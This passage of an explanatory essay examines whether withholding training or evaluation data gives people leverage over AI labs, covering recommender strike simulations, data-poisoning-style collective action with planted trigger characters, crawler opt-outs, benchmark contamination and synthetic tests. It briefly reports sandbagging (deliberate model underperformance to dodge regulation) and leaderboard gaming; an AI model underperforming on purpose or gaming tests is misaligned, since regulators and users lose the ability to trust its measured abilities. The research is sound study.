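The simulations covered two kinds of protest against a film recommendation site. Strikers delete all their ratings but keep using the site as guests, so they see films ranked by average rating instead of a personalized list. Boycotters delete their ratings and leave.

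To compare the two, Vincent and colleagues devised a measure called "surfaced hits". A hit is a film the user gave at least four stars. For example, a user might have rated ten of the held-back films and liked six. The system ranks the ten, and if the user liked five of its top six, it has surfaced five hits out of six. The measure adds up these counts for all users. Boycotters' hits count as zero, so the measure includes the loss of customers as well as the loss of accuracy.

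On the smaller dataset, the full system surfaced 77.4% of hits. A strike by a random 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, and a boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%. Nearly all the boycott's effect came from people leaving. If 30% of users left and everyone else's recommendations stayed the same, the system would surface about 54.2% of all hits, so the missing data explains roughly 0.3 points of the drop.

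The strike lowered the score by 0.7 points, which was 50.2% of the benefit of personalisation. The whole benefit is only 1.4 points on this measure because MovieLens users mostly give high ratings, so even an unpersonalised list ranked by average rating scores almost as well as the full system. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to the level of an algorithm from 1999.

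Vincent and colleagues argue that such small margins can be worth a lot, because Netflix linked personalisation to two to four times more engagement with recommended titles and to $1 billion in revenue. But the revenue figure compares having personalisation with not having it, at a different company, so it doesn't show what losing half of the benefit would cost.

The claim that a 30% strike is realistic is based on surveys in Europe and the US, which found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product, or deliberately bought one, for political reasons. That figure is probably too high for a strike, because the people surveyed chose their own targets at different times, while a strike needs everyone to act against one company at once.

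### Why scale weakens a strike

The same strike did less damage to the larger dataset, especially to people who hadn't joined it.

| When 30% of users strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers | 25.4% | 4.2% |

A large dataset contains ratings from many people with similar tastes. If one fan of French comedies deletes her ratings, the algorithm can still learn what such people like from hundreds of others. On the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike before non-strikers' recommendations worsened as much as they had on the smaller dataset.

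The strikers' own loss doesn't shrink with a larger dataset, because a recommender can't personalise a list for someone whose ratings it doesn't have. If 30% of users lose the whole benefit of personalisation, they account for about 30 percentage points of the total loss on either dataset, which is roughly four-fifths of the loss on the larger one.

Withholding evaluation data lacks this part of a strike's power. An expert who stops writing tests for a lab can still use the same chatbot, which works as well as before. Only the harm to other people applies to evaluation, and that harm was small on the larger dataset.

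### Like-minded strikers

Vincent and colleagues also simulated strikes by people with something in common, such as an age group or a favourite genre. Half of each group went on strike, and the researchers compared the effect on the other half with the effect on users outside the group.

| Group, half of it on strike | Change in hits, rest of the group | Change in hits, users outside the group | Ratio |
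|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% | 1.1 |
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% | 4.2 |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% | 7.2 |
| Under-18s | −0.27% | −0.03% | 9.0 |
| Artists | +0.15% | −0.07% | −2.3 |

Horror fans' ratings contain information about horror films that other people's ratings mostly lack. When half of the fans deleted their ratings, the algorithm had little other data on horror films to learn from, and the remaining fans got worse recommendation lists. Men supplied about three-quarters of all the ratings, so their strike hurt everyone to a similar degree.

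The evidence for this explanation is moderate. The ratio tended to be higher for groups with more distinctive viewing habits, with a correlation of 0.55. But a rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme cases, was only 0.18 and not statistically significant, so a few unusual groups may account for most of the pattern. When half the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

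Still, the horror fans' result somewhat supports the hope that a few specialists could have leverage. A small group can do noticeable damage in its own area if nobody else's data covers it. But the damage falls on people like the strikers. Vincent and colleagues expect that some women would refuse to join a strike that made an important service worse for other women. Children's heart specialists would have a similar reason to hesitate before refusing to test a medical model, since their own patients might receive the untested advice.

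### Giving the data to a rival

Vincent and Hecht compared strikes with donations of data to a small competitor. They used four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which images Pinterest users would save, classifying pictures, and detecting toxic comments. Their measure was how far the competitor had caught up:

(competitor's performance − baseline) ÷ (large company's performance − baseline)

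The baseline is the performance of a system with almost no data. Suppose it is 50% accuracy, and the large company reaches 100%. If donated data raises the competitor to 70%, the competitor has gained 20 points over the baseline, compared with the large company's 50, a ratio of 0.4. If the donors also delete their data from the large company and its accuracy falls to 90%, the ratio rises to 20 out of 40, or 0.5.

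In the simulations, deletion helped much less than in this example. Donations from 5% of users were enough to bring the competitor halfway on all four tasks. When 30% of users donated, also deleting their data from the large company added at most 0.05 to the ratio. Even when half of all users took part, deletion added only 0.03 on the Pinterest task and 0.09 on toxic comments, where it helped most.

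The competitor gained so much because it trained on the donated data. A rival lab that receives tests instead learns how good its model is, and can perhaps prove it to customers, but the tests don't improve the model. The donors would be giving the lab a marketing advantage, and the simulations can't measure how large it would be.

### Altering data instead of withholding it

Small groups do far better in simulations where they change their data instead of withholding it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) modelled a group that wants a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to respond to a signal. For example, freelancers on a job site might all add the same odd character to their CVs and label themselves as software developers. If the plan works, the site's model will later classify any CV with that character as a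 software developer's.

For a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least:

1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × Δ

Here α is the group's share of the population, ξ is how often the signal already occurs in ordinary data, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the signal is linked to some other category in that data. If one CV in 10,000 already contains the character and Δ is 1, a group of 0.1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the character were ten times as common, the group would need about 1% of users for the same guarantee.

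Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each CV with IT skills. Fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for near-perfect success. When members could change the text but not the labels, they needed to alter a few hundred CVs.

Deleting 100 of those CVs would have removed about 0.3% of the data and hardly affected the model. Altering them works because the model has no other evidence about a rare signal, so a few examples determine what it learns about that signal.

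Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) conclude in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to groups that alter their data. The groups they studied first pool their data to work out the best alteration. Their estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so a group 100 times larger has about a tenth of the error. The same share of users can therefore plan better on a larger platform. The experiments used synthetic data, and the result doesn't apply to people who only withhold their data.

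*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups at once. Groups that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone could succeed only about 25% of the time when both acted. In one case, the groups interfered with each other even though they had chosen different characters and different job categories, because the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two unusual characters as identical. The groups would probably not have known this.

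In a separate test with film ratings, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extend the theory to more groups.

*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) examined mistakes within one group. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words and apply a particular label, but some used the wrong character and a random label. With a group of about 100 people among 20,000, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60% as mistakes became more common. About 50 people with a 10% error rate did better than 100 people with a 40% error rate, even though the larger group had more people who followed the instructions correctly (about 60 against 45), because the mistakes did harm by teaching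 the model conflicting patterns.

Careless participants do less damage in a data strike than in these experiments. A striker who forgets to delete some ratings leaves the company with a little more data, but doesn't give the model conflicting evidence about what the other strikers want. Small, disciplined groups therefore have less of an advantage in a strike.

More importantly, a group can plant a signal only in data that a model learns from, and models don't learn from evaluation data. An expert who submits a wrong reference answer lowers the model's score on one question, and an engineer who investigates the failure may notice the error. The success of 100 altered CVs is therefore poor evidence that 100 evaluators could change how a model behaves.

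### What language models lose when websites opt out

Language models learn from far more text than any recommender learns from ratings, so withholding data should be even less effective against them. Websites have provided a partial test. Many now use a file called robots.txt to ask the programs that collect training text for AI companies not to copy their pages, though compliance is voluntary.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much performance a model loses if its developer respects websites' blocks on AI crawlers. They took a large collection of web text and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained one model on the full text and one on the filtered text, each with 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data.

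Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, the average was 42.6%. Scores did not drop even on questions about recent events and political claims.

One reason is that other sites republish the news, and a publisher that withdraws its own pages has little control over the copies. Before the filtering, 0.35% of documents shared 50 consecutive tokens with something on the *New York Times* website. After the filtering removed every site that had opted out, including that newspaper's, 0.27% still did.

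The model trained without the blocked sites did do worse on facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead it. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues continued training a model that had not seen the blocked sites, with or without particular groups of them. Medical sites made a noticeable difference to its medical knowledge. This fits the result for horror fans, since specialised publishers have material that the rest of the web doesn't duplicate.

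These models were tiny compared with a frontier lab's. Both scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. A model that knows so little advanced material can't lose much of it, so the experiment may understate what a frontier model would lose. On the other hand, the developers of a larger open model have accepted the same restriction. *Apertus* (2025) describes how they retroactively applied opt-outs from popular AI crawlers, removing text from the sites that had blocked them. They lost more text in English than in other languages.

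News publishers that blocked AI crawlers appear to have lost traffic as a result. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked the crawlers, mostly in mid-to-late 2023. Comparing publishers that had blocked with those that hadn't yet or never did, they found that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. Some of those visits came from bots, but a panel that tracks only human browsing showed a similar, though less precisely estimated, drop.

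Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers that had blocked access, so fewer readers thought of visiting them. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. For general news, blocking seems to have hurt the publishers more than it hurt the models.

The balance could change over a longer period. According to *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million, and restrictions are most common among high-quality media. If the best publishers leave first, the remaining text gets worse. The paper also models sites that depend on visitors and lose them to AI answers. Fan and colleagues measured the loss of existing articles, which others had often copied, but there would be no copies of articles that were never written because a publisher ran out of money.

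### Withholding tests is a different experiment

All of these studies change a model's training data, which makes the model worse or changes its behavior. Withholding evaluation data makes a model's quality harder to judge without making the model itself worse. The lab is harmed only if it then makes worse decisions or can't convince others that the model is good. For example, it might release the weaker of two versions, miss a dangerous flaw, or fail to win a hospital's business.

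A calculation shows how this loss might grow. Suppose a lab has two versions of a model, one of which would answer 72% of all possible questions correctly and the other 70%. The lab doesn't know which is which, so it tests both and releases the one with the higher score. Assume the two versions' errors are independent.

| Questions available | Chance of choosing the better version |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 94% |
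| 1,750 (30% withheld) | 90% |
| 250 (90% withheld) | 69% |
| 0 | 50% |

A strike by 30% of the question writers barely affects the decision. Broad tests have diminishing returns, as training data does, because each additional question adds less certainty than the one before. The lab would do even better in practice than in the table, because two versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes a small difference between them easier to detect.

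If specialists withhold every question on a subject, the lab has to guess which version of its model is better at it. For a subject like bird anatomy, having to guess does most labs very little harm. A simulation of an evaluation strike would therefore have to include the decisions that depend on the test, as well as the number of questions withheld.

### A simulated market for evaluations

Dave and colleagues built an artificial market that includes many of those decisions. It has six labs, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. All choices follow fixed rules in some runs, while in others language models play the labs, the regulator and the funders.

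In the simulation, each lab's model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (tasks the model carries out by itself). A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random error. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average of them, with weights that reflect what customers need. Dave and colleagues compare each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best. If the score is higher, the benchmark overstates how satisfied those customers are.

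The researchers then switched all 13 benchmarks from public to private. In the simulation, a private benchmark hides its questions and weights the six abilities somewhat differently from the public version. The different weights represent several ways public and held-out tests diverge, including contamination. With language models playing the labs, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

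The clinical reasoning benchmark shows how a private test can become more misleading. Despite its name, it depends mainly on knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. The 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the labs invest in reasoning. The private version of the clinical test moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning, which the labs have become better at.

Suppose a lab's model has 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge, and these are the only abilities tested. The public version of the benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, so the model scores 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the private version weights the two equally, the model scores 0.65. Its score rises even though the model hasn't changed and its medical users are no more satisfied. This result depends on the mix of benchmarks. When the market started with a test of specialist knowledge,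 the gap on the clinical and legal benchmarks never widened in the rule-based runs.

Dave and colleagues found that making benchmarks private had no consistent effect by itself, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence labs by hiding tests. In two of their checks, they made the benchmarks private but kept the weights the same, and the gap on each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce.

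The researchers also rescored the same models under both sets of weights. In the rule-based runs, the change in weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps, and the researchers detected no change in the abilities of the labs' models on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Making the tests private changed the scores much more than it changed the models. The rescoring covered only the rule-based runs, so labs run by language models might respond more strongly.

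The simulation does not model a strike. The labs cannot see the questions in the private benchmarks, but they still receive their scores. The evaluator never refuses to test a model, sets a price or asks for a change in behavior. The simulated labs also have no internal tests, whereas a real lab that lost access to outside evaluators could fall back on its own. Adding a strike to this simulation would therefore probably make strikes look more powerful than they are.

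The simulated market shows why a lab might care about missing a flaw. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading lab's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. If outside tests could have caught the problem first, withholding them would have greatly harmed that lab. To estimate this harm, a simulation would need tests that can prevent incidents, and labs that can write some of those tests themselves.

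## Does benchmark contamination make fresh evaluation data scarce?

Labs already have every published test, so a data strike can hurt them only if they need new ones. They often do, because contamination makes some tests unreliable and models master others. These two causes create demand for different kinds of new questions, so they affect suppliers' leverage differently.

### How a test loses its value

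The most obvious cause of contamination is a copy of the test in a model's training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. One of the later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported the model's performance. The developers have since fixed the mistake, which outsiders could find only because the data was open.

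Training on copies of a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score considerably. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The same model averaged 53.3% when trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks' own questions. With 1.2 million ordinary examples and no benchmark questions, it averaged 61.2%.

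Developers usually remove text that matches a test from their training data, but a question with the same logic in different words gets through. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such near-copies of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, in all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its earlier data. They found at least one near-copy for every MBPP problem and for 76% of CodeForces problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-copies.

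To measure the effect, they took MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as short stories, and generated four near-copies of each puzzle in one half of it. They put these 500 near-copies into a set of 10,000 training examples, matching the rate per problem they had estimated for MBPP. After training on this set, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the puzzles than they did after training on clean examples. Near-copies of one benchmark made up 5% of the examples, which is a large share, and nobody outside the frontier labs knows how their data compares. Still, the result shows that when owners publish half of a test and hide the rest, training on the public half can inflate scores on the hidden half too.

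A lab can also train on the kind of task a test contains, without copying any particular question. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this by training three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from the ranking site Arena. On a set of difficult Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a fixed rival, respectively, according to a model judge. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the version with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the one with none.

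This would be ordinary product improvement if Arena's users resembled a lab's customers, but Singh and colleagues think they probably don't. Software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

A lab can raise its score without changing its training by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the month before the company released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered one of their own models twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, a lab that entered 27 identical models and kept the highest score would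 gain about 22 points on average from luck alone. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the result.

Finally, testing a model that runs on the lab's own servers means sending the lab the questions, which it can record. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where candidates remember little of what they saw and rarely share it widely.

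Some labs also receive more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Old prompts help somewhat to predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena's voters therefore give the largest labs practice material as well as a ranking.

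### How researchers measure contamination

To measure how much memorization inflates a model's score, researchers need questions that match the old ones but can't have been in its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new version of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote the new problems without help from AI, and the researchers kept 1,205 that matched the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people tried to pick out one new problem mixed with four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

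The worst models scored up to 8% lower on the twin, but the leading models did about as well on it as on the original. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had also seen some of the old problems, but were good enough at arithmetic to solve new ones just as well.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built a new set of questions to match part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They accepted the new questions only after models older than the benchmark scored equally well on both sets, software rated the two sets as similar in meaning, and neither a trained classifier nor human volunteers could reliably tell them apart. Of the 20 newer models they tested, some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new set than on the original, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points lower.

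GPT-4's scores were therefore inflated little or not at all on arithmetic, but a lot on misconceptions. This is likely because a capable model can work out an arithmetic answer but has to know whether a popular belief is false, so remembering the answer helps more on misconceptions. Two benchmarks from 2024 are thin evidence, but they suggest that tests of honesty may become unreliable faster than tests of reasoning. That would make fresh tests especially valuable to people who care about a model's values.

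More recent work has looked for memorised answers directly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects, each with a human-written fix. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks.

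OpenAI also had engineers re-examine 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), such as automatic tests that require a function name not given in the task. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a model with no inside knowledge should struggle to score above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

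### How long tests last

Even a test that nobody leaks can stop being useful within a couple of years. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes how quickly models mastered successive mathematics tests. The latest example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

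| Benchmark | Released | Models first scored over 90% | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years |
| MATH | 2021 | 2024 | 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |

The broadest survey of saturation is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

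Saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to separate, and Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or more. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 400 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an index of 0.44, which doesn't count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats the 400 questions as 20 and raises the index to 0.96. When they tried the usual formula on their data, the ranking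 of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The survey is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated. The index can also be high when all the leading models do equally badly.

Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private. Privacy alone also had no consistent benefit in Dave and colleagues' simulated market. Hiding a test can keep models from memorising it, but they can still get better at the subject. Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, which is somewhat encouraging for experts who want to bargain.

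### Real ability and the need for harder questions

Contamination can't easily explain the 97.6% score on FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. A model that had memorised the 28 accessible problems and could solve nothing else would score 58% on the original set. Unless the benchmark's revision removed most of the withheld problems, a model can reach 97.6% only by solving them.

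Earlier models were already solving hidden problems. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were hidden. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the hidden Tier 4 problems and 25% of those OpenAI had access to. On the easier tiers, it solved 42% of the hidden problems and 52% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

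Who can replace a test depends on why it stopped being useful. If contamination spoiled it, the lab needs new questions of similar difficulty, which anyone able to write the old questions can supply. For school arithmetic, a great many people can. If models have mastered the subject, the lab needs harder questions, which fewer people can write. Those experts then have more leverage, until models can answer every question that the experts can write and answer themselves.

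Parts of mathematics are close to that point, and test-makers have responded by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, so there's no answer key to leak. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

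A strike could do little to affect a test like this. Bloom, a mathematician, chose the 68 problems from 652 on a public website, and a program checks the solutions. Mathematicians could refuse to help select or translate problems, but they can't withhold the problems, which are already public. Most professions are different, because no program can check whether a legal brief is persuasive or a treatment plan is wise. Saturation therefore probably increases the leverage of doctors and lawyers more than that of mathematicians.

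### What scarcity does for suppliers

Labs want tests their models haven't seen. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it promised to invest in privately written benchmarks and asked academia and the rest of the industry to do the same. It called this approach expensive but increasingly necessary, and gave GDPval, its test of professional work, as an example. The experts who write and grade such tests have more bargaining power than they would if old tests stayed reliable.

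But a lab can get unseen questions without bargaining for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have learned about the older flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test internally, using flaws from the previous three months. New software flaws, court rulings and scientific papers appear every week, and a lab's staff can turn many of them into questions. They may still need outside experts to judge the answers, so graders are harder to replace than question writers here too.

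Suppliers can't withdraw a published test, so a lab can keep using it during a strike. The lab's loss therefore also depends on how misleading the old questions have become. Based on the 2024 evidence, a leading lab that had to keep using GSM8K would have lost very little, while one that relied on TruthfulQA could have overestimated its model by 11 points or more.

A lab may even prefer the misleading test for marketing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, found that commercial competition often shapes how companies use benchmarks. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark. A company that spends that much on a high score has little commercial reason to pay for a test that would lower it by ten points.

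A lab's engineers need accurate results, but they can get them from private tests and not publish them. Labs do sometimes publicly abandon a compromised test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. That decision probably did OpenAI little harm, though, because its rivals' scores were compromised as well.

Buyers and regulators have stronger reasons to insist on an honest public test. But a regulator's test can give a lab a reason to want a low score. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, a label that brings extra duties. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform (sandbagging). Suppliers who refused to provide such a test would then help the lab, unless the law prevented it from releasing an untested model.

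### Using a test without giving it away

Suppliers can make their questions last longer by keeping them private and releasing only the results. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content (its questions and answers) private while publishing its design (what it measures and why its scores are valid). The SAT, the American university admissions test, works this way. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

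A public design matters because outsiders have to take a secret test partly on trust. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that both runs private tests and sells services to labs could favour its customers. They consider SEAL, Scale AI's set of private leaderboards, strong on secrecy but weaker on openness about its design. Government bodies can have an advantage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no face recognition product to sell, tests vendors' software on images it never gives them and publishes detailed results.

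An owner that runs its own test controls the conditions as well as the questions. ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs an interactive reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of tasks with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000. OpenAI's announcement reported 99.9%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, attributes the higher score to an adapter built specially to connect the model to the test. Contamination did not cause the gap, but if the owner had not run the test, the public might have seen only the higher score.

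If the model runs on the lab's servers, the owner of the test questions can require the lab to agree not to store or train on them, but can't easily verify that it complies. Zhang and colleagues had to send their arithmetic problems to labs. They believed that labs don't usually train on such material, but kept a small reserve of unused problems in case they were wrong.

A reserve lets the owner check for a leak by comparing a later model's scores on used and unused questions. But if a leak raised the score on used questions from 50% to 60%, the owner would need about 385 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. Expert-written tests are often much smaller, and even the 30-point gap on FrontierMath Tier 4 wasn't statistically significant. The comparison could also miss part of a leak, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on near-copies of some questions can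 raise scores on the rest.

Running the model somewhere the lab can't record the questions would be safer. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealed testing environments as part of PeerBench, a system that so far exists as a prototype. Before each round, the people running the test would publish a hash, a short code computed from the questions and answers. When they later reveal some of the questions, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. A frontier lab would have to let its model run outside its own servers or accept strict outside monitoring of those servers, and it may refuse.

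PeerBench would retire and replace a fixed share of its questions every round. Replacing a fifth of a 1,000-question test, for example, would take 200 new questions each round. The people who write questions for such a test could therefore stop it from continuing by withholding new ones, unlike those who write a one-off exam.

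## Can labs replace withheld evaluations with synthetic ones?

A lab that loses its question writers or graders can use AI models instead, and how well it can manage without those people depends largely on how well the models do the work. Models can already write many usable questions for far less than experts charge. They are worse at replacing human graders, especially when no program can check the answers and the model being tested is as good as the model judging it.

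### Questions written by models

Labs have used model-written tests for years. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a collection of questions about how models behave, many of them written by a language model. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* later found that some of the model-written questions had hallucinated content, missing answer choices or hints in the answer choices. The human-written questions had faults too. Models also responded very differently to human-written and model-written questions in the same category, so one kind could not simply replace the other.

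Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. The instructions originally given to human workers produced few valid questions, so the researchers revised the instructions several times and added automatic filters. After these changes, about 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions followed the original guidelines.

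Language researchers who compared human-written and synthetic versions often preferred the synthetic ones, but the synthetic questions were generally easier. On DROP, for example, o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on the synthetic ones.

The synthetic version of CondaQA also ranked models differently. On its strictest measure, a model must answer a question correctly for all four variants of a passage.

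| Model | Human-written CondaQA | Model-written CondaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

Llama fell from first place to last. All three OpenAI models did better on the version that an OpenAI model wrote, and the other two models did worse, which is consistent with favouritism toward related models. However, judging by the percentages, each version had only about 44 sets of passages, so chance could explain much of the change.

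The synthetic tests still needed people to check them. Gill and colleagues paid 59 people to answer the new questions, and kept a question only if at least two out of three people gave the same answer. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744. Ordinary readers could answer the questions because the passages came from Wikipedia. Cardiologists would have to check a synthetic cardiology test, and they might be the people on strike.

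In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried model-written tests on a larger scale. They summarised human-made benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs as lists of topics and requirements. Models then wrote 16,669 questions from these lists, and a panel of other models answered them. Automatic checks and a model judge rejected 3.5% of the questions from GPT-5 mini, the most reliable writer, and 14.1% of those from the least reliable.

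The correlation between models' skill at answering questions and their skill at writing them was only 0.37, so a lab's best model won't necessarily write the best tests. The synthetic tests also reproduced the expected ranking of models much better in some fields than in others. Models usually did only modestly better on questions written by their own developer's models, so the pattern in the CondaQA table may not be typical.

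The synthetic tests in this experiment took their topics from existing human-written benchmarks. This dependence limits how far models can extend testing into a new field, but it doesn't help a strike much, because the existing benchmarks are public and a lab can keep making new questions from them for as long as the strike lasts.

### Tests made from documents

A lab can also start from ordinary documents, such as medical guidelines or court rulings. *YourBench* (2025) describes free software that splits each document into sections and gives several models one section at a time, with a summary of the whole document. The models write questions and answers, and quote the text that supports each answer. A program then discards questions whose quotations don't closely match the document and merges questions that are nearly the same.

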